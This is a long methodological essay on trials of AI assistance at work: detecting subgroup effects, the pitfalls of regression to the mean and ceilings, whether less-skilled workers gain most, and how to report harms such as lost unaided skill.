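If the team has a skill score for each person, it can replace the novice variable in the equation with that score. Then β₃ shows how much the effect of AI changes with each point of skill. Hopewell and colleagues consider this stronger than splitting people into groups, which discards information and requires a cut-point. The simple version assumes a straight-line relationship between skill and the effect of AI, so the team should also plot the effect against skill.

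Even a clear interaction doesn't show that inexperience caused the larger gain. The firm randomised who got access to AI, but not who was a novice. If its novices are also younger and have used chatbots more, either difference could explain why they gained more.

### What the test costs

Interaction tests need many more people than tests of the average effect. Let σ be the standard deviation within each group and arm, and *N* the total number of people, split equally between the two groups and the two arms. The average effect compares two sets of *N*/2 people, so its standard error is

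√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The difference in effects involves four sets of *N*/4 people, and the uncertainty of all four adds up:

√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

When the two groups are the same size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a team needs four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the average. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, the team needs 16 times as many people to detect it as reliably.

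For the translators, a trial with 200 people has about an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.8 pages. The table shows how many people are needed for the same chance under different patterns of effects with that average.

| Novices' gain | Experts' gain | Difference | People needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 (half the average effect) | 3,200 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 (equal to the average effect) | 800 |
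| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 (twice the average effect) | 200 |

Gelman explains the calculation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He treats the first row as a reasonable default because he assumes that a treatment that works usually works to a broadly similar degree for different people. Some readers of the post dispute this assumption. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends about four times the sample, which is enough only if the difference is as large as the average effect. Its own example of a weak test, a comparison of novices and experts with a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference, fits the 16-fold case better.

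With 200 translators and a true difference of 0.4 pages, the test has that same 10% chance of reaching significance. An observed difference must be at least 1.1 pages to be significant, and significant results that favour novices would average about 1.4 pages, more than three times the true difference. If a small trial finds significant levelling, its estimate is therefore probably too large.

Finding no difference between groups in a small trial doesn't show that they gain equally. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such results can give a false sense of consistency. For the translators, the interval of −0.7 to 1.5 is consistent with novices gaining much more than experts, or somewhat less.

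Uneven groups require an even larger sample. If only 20% of the translators were novices, the firm would need about 56% more people than with an equal split to get the same precision.

### Regression to the mean

A team often sorts people by a pre-test, then compares how much each group improves. Suppose half the variance in pre-test marks reflects real skill and half is luck on the day. The bottom half of the translators average 40 marks and the top half average 60. Many in the bottom half were unlucky, and their bad luck won't carry over to the next test. Without any help, the bottom half will average about 45 on that test and the top half about 55. This movement towards the average is called regression to the mean.

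Now suppose AI adds exactly 4 marks for everyone.

| | Pre-test | Final test without AI | Final test with AI | Gain with AI | AI arm minus control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | 40 | 45 | 49 | +9 | +4 |
| Top half | 60 | 55 | 59 | −1 | +4 |

If every translator had AI, the team would wrongly conclude that it helps weak translators a lot and slightly harms strong ones. A randomised control arm prevents this error because regression to the mean affects both arms equally. Subtracting the control arm's changes (+5 for the weaker half, −5 for the stronger half) from the AI arm's leaves a gain of 4 marks for each half.

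The control arm doesn't help if the analyst uses the same results to sort people and to measure the effect. This can easily happen when researchers randomise tasks. Suppose each translator does some documents with AI and some without, and the analyst labels them weak or strong by their marks without AI. If those marks are as noisy as the pre-test, the weak half will again seem to gain 9 marks and the strong half to lose 1, even though the researchers chose at random which documents were done with AI. The analyst should sort people by their marks on a separate set of documents.

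*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) shows how large this distortion can be, in tests of AI agents rather than people. The agents did tasks with and without "skills", packaged instructions for a type of work. Where agents had succeeded at least 80% of the time without the instructions, adding them seemed to lower the success rate by 20.8 percentage points. On trials that had not been used to select these cases, the loss was 0.1 points (95% interval from a loss of 4.9 to a gain of 4.7).

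A subtler version arises when a team has no pre-test and uses the control arm's results to predict how well each person would do without AI, based on traits such as age and education. Each control participant's luck then affects their own prediction. Controls with low predictions will tend to have had bad luck, while people in the AI arm with low predictions won't, so the estimated benefit of AI for the "weak" group is too high. Abadie, Chingos and West call this endogenous stratification in a 2018 paper that *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (2026) cites. The team can avoid this bias by leaving each person's own result out of their prediction, or by using data from before the trial.

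If people are sorted by something that AI can change, the control arm is also no longer a fair comparison. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, describe a trial of intensive insulin treatment that seemed to raise deaths among patients with short stays in intensive care and lower them among patients with long stays. But the treatment shortened stays, so the short-stay patients in the two arms were no longer alike. The same would happen if an analyst compared "fast finishers" between the arms of a trial of AI-assisted translation. The fast finishers in the AI arm would include weaker translators whom the tool had sped up, so AI would seem to lower the quality of fast translators' work.

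With a proper control arm, a noisy pre-test tends to hide real levelling. Suppose AI adds 6 marks for the truly weaker half and 2 for the stronger half. If marks follow a bell curve, the pre-test above puts only 75% of people in the correct half. The measured gains would then be 5 and 3, and detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many people. *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker‐strategy design* reports a similar increase in medicine, where the smallest adequate trial grows from 142 patients with a perfect test to 422 with one that is right 80% of the time.

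### Ceilings

A marking scale with a maximum can also make AI seem to help novices more than experts when it helps both equally. Suppose graders mark translations out of 10, and AI improves everyone's work by the equivalent of 2 marks. Without AI, half the novices score 4 and half score 6, and with AI they score 6 and 8. Half the experts score 8 and half score 10 without AI, and with it they all score 10, the highest mark available. The measured gain averages 2 marks for novices and 1 for experts.

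An interaction test can't detect this problem, because the difference in marks is real and would be highly significant in a large trial. The warning sign is the share of people with the top mark, which rises from 50% to 100% among the experts and stays at zero among the novices.

*SkillAudit* (2026), another test of instructions for AI agents, separately counts cases where the agent already passes every item without the instructions. In these cases, the measured gain can only be zero or negative, however good the instructions are. With the stronger models, they account for most of the results that showed no gain.

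Kelly and colleagues want teams to check for ceilings in a pilot, when they can still choose harder tasks. Removing everyone with a top mark afterwards doesn't fix the problem, because AI affects who gets one. A task can also be too hard. If novices score zero with or without AI, this floor hides any progress they make and can make experts seem to gain more.

Sometimes the top of the scale is also the limit of how good the work can be. If a 10 means the client can't find anything to correct, experts who already score 10 have less to gain, at least in quality. The report should explain what the top score means.

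### Percentages and absolute gains

Even with no ceiling and no noise, the answer can depend on the unit. Suppose AI has the following effects over an eight-hour day.

| | Novices | Experts | Who gains more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages a day | 8 to 10 | 12 to 14.4 | |
| Absolute gain | 2 pages | 2.4 pages | Experts |
| Percentage gain | 25% | 20% | Novices |
| Time saved per page | 12 minutes | 6.7 minutes | Novices |

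With AI, the gap between the groups grows from 4 pages to 4.4, but it shrinks in percentage terms, with experts producing 44% more than novices instead of 50% more. In a large enough trial, the interaction tests for pages and for percentages would both be significant, in opposite directions.

Success rates behave the same way. If AI raises novices' success from 10% to 20% and experts' from 50% to 65%, novices double their rate but experts gain more percentage points. Analysts often use logit regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It measures effects on the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and here it would show a larger effect for novices. Uri Simonsohn, on the statistics blog Data Colada, warns that the sign of an interaction in a logit regression need not match the sign of the interaction's effect on the outcome itself.

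The choice between absolute and percentage gains depends on the decision the result will inform. A firm that sells pages should care about the absolute gain, while someone studying relative pay may prefer percentages. The team should choose the main measure in advance and report both. A finding that AI helps one group and harms the other is more robust, because switching between the two measures can't reverse it.

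### Criteria for believing a subgroup claim

ICEMAN is an instrument for judging claims that a treatment works better in one group than another. To develop it, Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues collected 36 candidate criteria from 150 publications, agreed on the most important ones in a panel of 15, and tested drafts with 17 users (*Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, 2020). The version for single trials has five main questions, each with four possible answers.

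| Question | Most credible answer | Least credible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team correctly predict the direction? | Yes, in a protocol written beforehand | No, it had the idea afterwards or predicted the opposite |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | Yes, such as a significant difference in a related trial | No, it points the other way |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | P is 0.005 or less | P is above 0.05 |
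| Did the team test only a few characteristics? | Three or fewer according to the protocol, or it allowed for the number | More than about ten, with no allowance |
| Did it avoid arbitrary cut-points? | It used the full range of scores | It chose the cut-point from the data |

Predicting the direction in advance matters because almost any difference can seem reasonable afterwards. Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a trial of neck artery surgery in which researchers tested more than 20 characteristics and found that the operation seemed less beneficial for patients on low-dose aspirin. A later trial that randomised the aspirin dose had the opposite result.

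Suppose researchers ran a larger translators' trial in which they registered the prediction that novices would gain more, defined novices in advance as people with under two years' experience, and tested only two characteristics. The interaction P value is 0.03 and there is no earlier evidence. The answers on chance and earlier evidence probably reduce credibility, so the rating should usually be "moderate" at most, which corresponds to roughly a 50% to 75% probability that the difference is real. When credibility is low or very low, the ICEMAN guidance is to use the overall effect for every group. In the original trial of 200, this means expecting an effect of 0.8 pages for both novices and experts.

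Schandelmaier and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary and that nobody has established whether high ratings predict successful replication. A bigger weakness for AI trials is that none of the five questions covers ceiling effects. ICEMAN asks users to name one measure of effect and to check that researchers recorded the characteristic before or at random assignment, but levelling that comes entirely from the marking scale could still get the best answer to every question.

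### What to report for each subgroup

Hopewell and colleagues ask authors to say which subgroups they examined and why, how they defined them, and how many they planned in advance. If authors test for an interaction, they should give the difference between the subgroups' effects with its confidence interval. Cruces and colleagues report this difference for education groups in the Argentine trial, with its significance level. The results for the 200 translators would fit in a small table.

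| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised and analysed, AI arm | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Randomised and analysed, control arm | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Average pages with AI (standard deviation) | 9.0 (2.0) | 12.6 (2.0) |
| Average pages without AI (standard deviation) | 8.0 (2.0) | 12.0 (2.0) |
| Effect in pages (95% interval) | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
| Effect as a share of the control average | 13% | 5% |
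| **Difference in effects (95% interval)** | **0.4 pages (−0.7 to 1.5), P = 0.48** | |

For a graded outcome, the table should also give the shares of people who got the highest and lowest possible marks in each group and arm. A team that used a pre-test to form the groups should report the test's reliability and when people took it.

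## Do less-skilled workers gain most?

The best-known claim from studies of AI at work is that AI helps less-skilled people most. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies with results by skill. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers in seven of them and widened it in three. Among the eight randomised trials, it narrowed the gap in five and widened it in three. These counts give every study equal weight, though some of the results are much more credible than others.

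### The customer-support rollout

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) analysed data on 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. Some got an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with the assistant.

The company introduced the assistant mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Managers chose who got it and when, so assignment wasn't random. Agents who later received it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's change after getting the assistant with changes in the same months among agents who didn't have it. This comparison removes fixed differences in ability, but not the bias that would arise if managers picked people who were about to improve anyway. The company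 had first randomised about 50 agents in a pilot, but the researchers had no record of who was in the control group.

The team measured skill by ranking agents on speed, share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction, then averaging the ranks over three months. The lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more issues an hour, a gain of 36%. The top fifth's hourly output did not change significantly, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Because this was a company rollout, there was no trial protocol in which the researchers could have named these groups beforehand.

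Some agents in the lowest fifth were probably there because of a bad three months, so regression to the mean could explain part of their gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by plotting output for the top, middle and bottom thirds. Output rose in all three after the assistant arrived, and the thirds did not converge, which they would have done if luck explained everything. However, a general gain from AI could hide a modest fall among agents who had been lucky.

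The results by length of service are more convincing, because the company knows each agent's length of service exactly and luck can't put an agent in the wrong group. AI helped agents in their first month resolve 0.7 more issues an hour, and the gain declined steadily to nothing for those with more than a year of service. The analysis adjusts for months of service, which matters because new agents improve quickly even without AI.

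### A randomised trial at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents an assistant, built on its Qwen models, that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. On average, access raised customers' ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

The team sorted agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the trial and reported interaction terms. The published effects are very close to the simple before-and-after changes among agents who had the assistant, although they look like dramatic levelling, with a gain of 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and a loss of 0.28 in the highest.

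| Agents' earlier ratings | Change among agents with the assistant | Published effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Third | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | −0.16 | −0.28 |

This similarity is a warning sign. Agents had about 37 ratings each before the trial. Single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so an average of 37 has a standard error of about 0.3. Many agents in the lowest fifth had therefore been unlucky, and their ratings would have risen even without AI. The control arm corrects for this only if the analyst subtracts the change among control agents *in the same fifth*. Ni and colleagues list adjustments for each agent and each day, which would subtract roughly the same change from every fifth. If they made no other adjustment, regression to the mean may account for much of the pattern.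 A column with the control agents' changes in each fifth would show whether it does.

Outcomes that the team didn't use to sort agents are less vulnerable to this problem, and they show a weaker pattern. Access shortened chats by 5.7% in the lowest fifth and had no clear effect in the highest. In the highest fifth, the share of customers who came back with the same issue within three days rose by 0.9 percentage points. The P value was just under 0.05, which is weak evidence of harm because this is one of 25 estimates (five outcomes in five groups). Even the "top performers" had less than a year's service, so the trial can't show how access affects veterans.

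### The consultants

In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, on tasks that suited GPT-4, quality rose by about 43% among consultants in the bottom half of initial performance and by 17% among those in the top half. Assignment to AI was random, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues had registered their main analyses. But comparing the two percentages does not test whether the effect of AI differed between the groups, which requires an interaction test.

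Reporting the gains as percentages probably doesn't explain the gap. The two halves would have gained the same number of points only if the top half had started about two and a half times as high as the bottom half, which seems unlikely among people hired by the same firm.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The abstract of the 2023 working paper gives both figures as increases over the consultants' own scores, so regression to the mean can distort them. In the earlier example of a pre-test that is half skill and half luck, the lower half moved from 40 to 45 marks without AI and the upper half from 60 to 55. If AI then raised everyone's score by 27.5%, the lower half would reach 57.4, a rise of 43% from the pre-test, and the upper half 70.1, a rise of 17%. The lower half would show the larger rise even though AI helped both halves equally in percentage terms and the upper half slightly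 more in marks.

The levelling may still have been real, because the real test may have been much more reliable than the imaginary one. But we can't tell levelling from luck using only the two famous numbers. We could do so by comparing consultants who had AI with control consultants in the same half.

### Education groups in Argentina

The Argentine trial avoids most of these problems. Cruces and colleagues registered their two groups in advance, divided by whether people had completed at least half of a post-secondary degree. They recruited a sample that would include both groups, assigned AI at random within it, and set out mainly to estimate how AI changed the gap between the groups. They also grouped people by education, which is fixed, rather than by a noisy score.

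Without AI, the more-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher on the business task. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about three-quarters smaller. The interaction is the reduction in the gap, about 0.41. With 1,174 people, its standard error should be roughly 0.12, giving an interval of about 0.2 to 0.6 and a P value well below 0.005. Scores in the AI arm remained spread out, so a ceiling effect probably doesn't explain the narrower gap. The result also held when the team moved the cutoff between the groups.

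It is more certain that AI narrowed the gap than that it closed three-quarters of it. By the same rough arithmetic, the remaining gap could be anywhere from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. The three-quarters figure also depends on the task, which the team had piloted to make it hard for less-educated people but still possible without AI. Cruces and colleagues mention a study of a representative British sample in which education made no difference to unaided performance, so AI would have had no gap to close on a task like that.

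The trial also does not show that having less education caused the larger gain, because the more-educated participants had about a year more work experience and were more likely to have used AI before (77% versus 68%).

### Results in the other direction

Cruces and colleagues also summarise several studies in which stronger performers gained more. In a field experiment, Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs AI business advice. Revenues and profits didn't change significantly on average, but businesses that had been doing well gained and those that had been doing badly lost.

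The contrast with office tasks may be due to the outcome measured. A grader can give high marks to a good email that AI wrote, but an entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business, act on it and bear the consequences of any mistakes. Higher-ability debaters also gained more in Roldan's experiment at a university debating competition, where they had to turn whatever the AI supplied into an argument and answer an opponent.

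Daniotti and colleagues used data on more than 160,000 software developers and found gains concentrated among experienced developers, with little evidence of benefit for those early in their careers. The study is far larger than any of the trials, but it is observational, and experienced developers who adopt AI may differ from their peers in ways that beginners who adopt it do not. Cui and colleagues, who studied firms that randomised access to GitHub Copilot, report larger effects among less-experienced developers. The two studies also cover different tools and settings, so neither result refutes the other.

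*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, suggests that who gains most depends on the type of task. It calls a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four features: required knowledge, unclear goals, dependence on other tasks, and need for context. Novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex ones is mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so a count of published results will lean towards novices gaining more, even if that is uncommon in complex work. The review also warns that some of the gains come from people who submit the AI's answer unchanged, which gives weak and strong participants similar marks.

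### Skill at using AI

Perhaps who gains most depends on some skill other than skill at the job. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) randomly assigned 179 university students, mostly engineers, to two arms. Both arms were to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. On the final exam, the AI arm averaged 56% of the available marks and the control arm averaged 48%.

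Anand and Idan tested several interactions to see which students gained more from AI. Grade averages didn't predict this (P = 0.59), and neither did scores on an exam before the study period (P = 0.2), but skill at prompting a model and checking its answers did (P < 0.05). They conclude that AI reduces traditional inequalities but creates a new one based on skill in using AI.

The first half of that conclusion is too strong. With this many students, the trial could reliably detect a difference between two equal-sized groups only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, nearly three times the average effect of AI. It could easily have missed AI substantially narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger students, or widening it. The positive result is also fragile, since it was one of at least four interactions tested, and a Bonferroni correction for four would require a P value below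 0.0125.

It's also unclear how AI skill was measured. In the paper's methods section, students rate their own skill, but in the results section it is inferred from their behaviour. Students who are confident with AI aren't necessarily competent with it, and readers need to know which group gained. More students dropped out of the control arm (20) than the AI arm (nine). Because the subject was language models, students who were good at using them may also have had a head start on the material.

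The idea is still plausible. In the Argentine trial's chat logs, more-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and used the assistant somewhat more effectively. Cruces and colleagues think this helps explain why the gap didn't close completely. A future trial could test the idea properly by giving everyone a short practical exercise with AI before random assignment and registering that score as the one characteristic of interest.

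### How one tool can narrow a gap and then widen it

Benzell and Myers offer a model in which both kinds of result can be correct. A job consists of several tasks, and a worker hands a task to the AI only if the AI is better at it. In the simplest version there are two tasks, which for a translator could be drafting and checking, and

output = √(drafting skill × checking skill)

The tasks complement each other, so being good at one makes improvement in the other more valuable.

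Suppose first that translators who are better at drafting are also better at checking. The strong translator has a skill of 12 at both tasks and produces 12 pages a day, while the weak one has a skill of 8 at both and produces 8. If an AI can draft with a skill of 10, only the weak translator uses it, and the gap narrows. Once the AI's skill passes 12, both use it and draft equally well. The strong translator is still better at checking, so each further improvement in the AI's drafting adds more to the strong translator's output.

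Suppose the translators have opposite strengths. The strong one has 18 at drafting and 8 at checking, and the weak one has 4 and 16. They still produce 12 and 8 pages. If the AI can only check, the strong translator benefits first, because checking is that person's weaker skill.

| AI's skill at its task | Skills go together, AI drafts: strong, weak (gap) | Opposite strengths, AI checks: strong, weak (gap) |
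|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12, 8 (4) | 12, 8 (4) |
| 10 | 12, 8.9 (3.1) | 13.4, 8 (5.4) |
| 12 | 12, 9.8 (2.2) | 14.7, 8 (6.7) |
| 18 | 14.7, 12 (2.7) | 18, 8.5 (9.5) |
| 40 | 21.9, 17.9 (4.0) | 26.8, 12.6 (14.2) |

In the middle column, a trial with the early AI would show levelling, but comparing the early AI with a much better one would show the opposite. When the translators have opposite strengths and the AI drafts, the weaker translator overtakes the stronger one as soon as the AI's skill passes 9. Readers could miss this reversal if a report gave only the size of the gap.

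Even in this model, whether inequality "rises again" depends partly on the unit. The gap in the middle column later widens when measured in pages, but as a percentage, the strong translator's lead falls from 50% to 22% and then stays there however good the AI becomes.

Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between 1,618 American workers' scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of a college admissions test, with no negative correlation in any industry or occupation. If the skills used at work are also positively correlated, an AI that is better than weak workers but not strong ones should narrow the gaps between them, as most of the trials found. The correlation could still be negative within one firm, because a firm that hires people of similar overall ability will tend to get some who are strong at one task and some who are strong at the other.

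In the 2026 version of the paper, Benzell and Myers describe a fall followed by a rise in many of the cases they study. This result comes from a model, and no trial has yet followed the same workers as the AI improved through both stages. The model also assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are. Some evidently don't, since consultants with GPT-4 did worse on the task designed to mislead it, and the weaker Kenyan businesses lost money. To test the model, a trial would have to measure how well each person and the AI do each task on their own. None of the trials above reports all of this.

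### Smaller gaps in output and lower inequality in pay

Even if AI really narrows the performance gap on one task, pay may not become more equal. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that these experiments give everyone the same work, while people in the economy do different work. If AI makes well-paid lawyers much more productive and does little for cleaners, the gap between occupations can widen while the gap among lawyers shrinks. Within a law firm, AI may replace the memo drafting that junior staff do sooner than the client work that partners do.

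A trial that gives workers a tool also can't measure whether firms will hire fewer of them as a result. Suppose the drafting AI narrows the gap between fast and slow translators from 4 pages to 2.2, and the firm then stops recruiting beginners. The trial would record levelling, but its data would not include the beginners who were never hired. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite American evidence that firms adopting AI cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, although Danish data show effects on employment and pay of under 1%. These comparisons lacked random assignment, so other differences between firms may explain part of the American fall.

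AI could also make pay more equal. If it lowers the expertise a job requires, more people can compete for well-paid work, which would hold down pay at the top. Lichtinger considers the net effect an open question.

The data from the customer-support study are far from enough to establish whether a smaller gap in output led to a smaller gap in pay. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so the pay gap could well have narrowed too. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no individual pay data, and the company could have responded by raising its targets.

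### How much of the claim survives

The models in these studies range from GPT-3 in the customer-support rollout to GPT-4.1 in Argentina in late 2025. In nearly all the studies, the AI supplied text and a person decided what to do with it. Newer systems can carry out a whole task as agents, and some developers in METR's late-2025 experiment used them that way. In Benzell and Myers's model, if an AI is better than everyone at every part of a job, everyone delegates all of it and the gap between workers on that job disappears. If people still have to choose the task, explain it and catch the errors, differences in those abilities could matter more than before. The older trials can't show which will happen.

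On short, self-contained writing and analysis tasks with models up to about GPT-4.1, less-skilled people probably did gain more. The Argentine trial is good evidence for this, and the results by length of service in customer support and by initial performance in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment also support it. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because several of the most quoted figures may partly reflect regression to the mean. The customer-service studies only weakly support the claim that AI makes the best workers worse.

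It is not a general rule that less-skilled workers gain most from AI. The Kenyan trial shows that weaker performers can lose while stronger ones gain, and most studies have not tested the complex work where that seems most likely. A firm with its own translators would learn more from a trial that registered a single measure of skill in advance and reported one interaction between AI access and skill, with its confidence interval, than from the average of the published studies.

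## Reporting harms

Most trials of AI assistance measure a benefit, such as faster work or better marks. But the people who gain most from AI can also be harmed by it. Novices, for example, may finish more work with AI but learn less from doing it. A harm is any unwanted effect of AI access or of taking part in the trial, on participants or on anyone else. Readers can weigh benefits against harms only if the researchers looked for both.

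### The CONSORT harms extension

*CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed guidance. It modifies 13 items of the CONSORT 2010 checklist, mostly by extending items about benefits to cover harms, and adds three new ones. CONSORT 2025 is more recent but covers harms more briefly.

Under the extension, authors define the harms they expect before the trial starts, as precisely as they define the main outcome. They explain how and when they looked for each one. In the results, they give the number of people assessed in each arm and the number harmed, even if it is zero. They also say who left the trial because of a harm, since the people harmed most may be missing from the final questionnaire. If they leave out any harm they measured, they explain why and say where to find the data.

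Junqueira and colleagues distinguish systematic assessment of harms, in which the team gives every participant the same question or test, from non-systematic assessment, in which it waits for people to complain. Suppose two of the 50 translators in the AI arm write to say that they now struggle to work without the tool, but 11 say so when the team asks all 50. Reporting only the two complaints would greatly understate the problem. Complaints are still worth recording because they can reveal harms nobody thought to ask about, but authors should list them separately.

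The team also has to ask both arms about problems. If only the AI arm gets a questionnaire, the control arm will seem to have none, although translating all day without AI can be stressful too.

Medical researchers often don't follow this guidance. In reviews covering 522 trials, 9% to 69% of trials followed the extension's 2004 version, depending on the item. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* checked 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery against the 2022 version and found that 24% adequately defined their outcomes for both benefits and harms.

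### Harms of AI assistance

AI trials need their own list of harms because chatbots don't cause drug side effects such as rashes or kidney failure. The table lists six kinds of harm, each with a definition that the translators' firm could set in advance.

| Harm | Possible definition | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker unaided performance | Fewer correct pages than the control arm when nobody has the tool | Test both arms without AI |
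| Over-reliance | Accepting a wrong suggestion from the tool | Include passages that the tool is known to get wrong, and compare the arms |
| Errors passed on | A wrong name or figure in a finished translation | Have a blinded editor check a random sample from each arm |
| Distress or dependence | A score above a fixed limit on a published scale | Give both arms the same questionnaire before and after |
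| Extra work for colleagues | More minutes of editing per page | Log editors' time for both arms |
| Harm to people outside the trial | A client acts on a mistranslation | Ask the clients of both arms a month later |

The Boston Consulting Group experiment measured over-reliance in roughly this way, using the business case designed to mislead GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 led to about one extra wrong recommendation for every eight consultants. Extra work for colleagues is harder to measure because it may come months later. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial of how easy code written with AI assistance is to maintain, which matters to whoever takes the code over. In trials of dangerous tasks, the last row would include the risk that participants leave with hazardous skills.

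### Why both arms need a test without AI

When participants have access to AI, their results reflect both their own skill and the tool's contribution. Testing both arms without AI measures participants' own skill separately.

The best-known example is the Turkish high-school mathematics trial in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 students practised in one of three arms. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one arm had GPT Base, a chat interface similar to ChatGPT, and another had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and was meant to give hints instead of answers. The control arm had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All the students then took an exam without help.

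The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that practice scores were 48% higher than the control arm's with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control arm, while those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as the control arm. If the trial had ended with the practice sessions, it would have shown a large benefit from GPT Base and missed the harm.

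Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the harm surprised him, because "you generally don't run a study expecting the treatment to hurt outcomes". His surprise is a good reason to include an unaided test even when everyone expects AI to help.

If students who used a chatbot score lower than the control arm, they may have lost a skill they had before the trial, or they may have learned less from practice because the chatbot did the difficult part. Both are harms, but they call for different remedies. Researchers can tell them apart only by giving a test of the same difficulty before the trial.

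### Programmers learning a new library

The same problem can arise at work, where people often learn new tools while using them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two short tasks with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4o. The tasks used Trio, a Python library that none of the participants had used before. Both arms could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. Participants then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

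The AI arm scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (P = 0.01). By a rough calculation, the 95% interval runs from 1 to 7 points, so the trial gives fairly good evidence of a harm but little idea of its size. The paper reports the difference as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% and 67%, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%. The discrepancy is small compared with the interval, but a table of each arm's average in points would have prevented it.

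The AI arm gained little in return. Its participants finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.39). However, everyone in the AI arm completed the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control arm ran out of time.

The largest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, or finding errors in code. This result is exploratory, since Shen and Tamkin hadn't registered that comparison, but it matters for whether to test people without AI. Someone has to check what the tool produces, and that takes some of the same skill, so programmers' unaided skill is relevant even if, as an employer might object, they will always have the tool.

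Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. The average was 39% among those who had it write all the code and 65% among those who only asked it about concepts. These groups had four and seven people, respectively, and people chose their own approach, so the second group may have scored higher because its members were more curious, not because they used AI in a better way.

Shen and Tamkin's pilots show how an unaided test can fail. In the first, 35% of the control arm used AI anyway, and in the second about 25% did, despite stricter warnings. Some participants also used it on the quiz. The team then moved to another recruitment platform, where it could check screen recordings. If people in the AI arm keep using AI during the test, the results won't show the harm, so a trial report should describe how the researchers prevented this.

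Results like these aren't limited to chat assistants. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

### When the AI disappears without warning

Both of those trials tested learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, with 1,222 American adults, that also tested whether people give up sooner. Participants in the AI arm worked on fraction problems or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and could get a complete answer by asking for it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both arms did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

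| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI arm, control arm) | Skipped without AI (AI arm, control arm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| 2: fractions, with a pre-test | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| 3: reading, with a pre-test | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

The first experiment is weak evidence of harm. The team excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI arm could use AI to solve those problems. As a result, the team excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control arm and only six of the 191 in the AI arm. If the 43 had been included and had solved none of the final problems, the control average would have been about 54%, and the apparent harm would have disappeared.

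Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They fixed it in the second experiment by excluding people based on a pre-test that everyone took without AI. The two arms then lost similar shares of participants, 12% and 13%. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained significant (P = 0.019), while the difference in skipping was no longer significant (P = 0.24). The reading experiment also used a pre-test and found larger effects on both measures, though with far fewer people.

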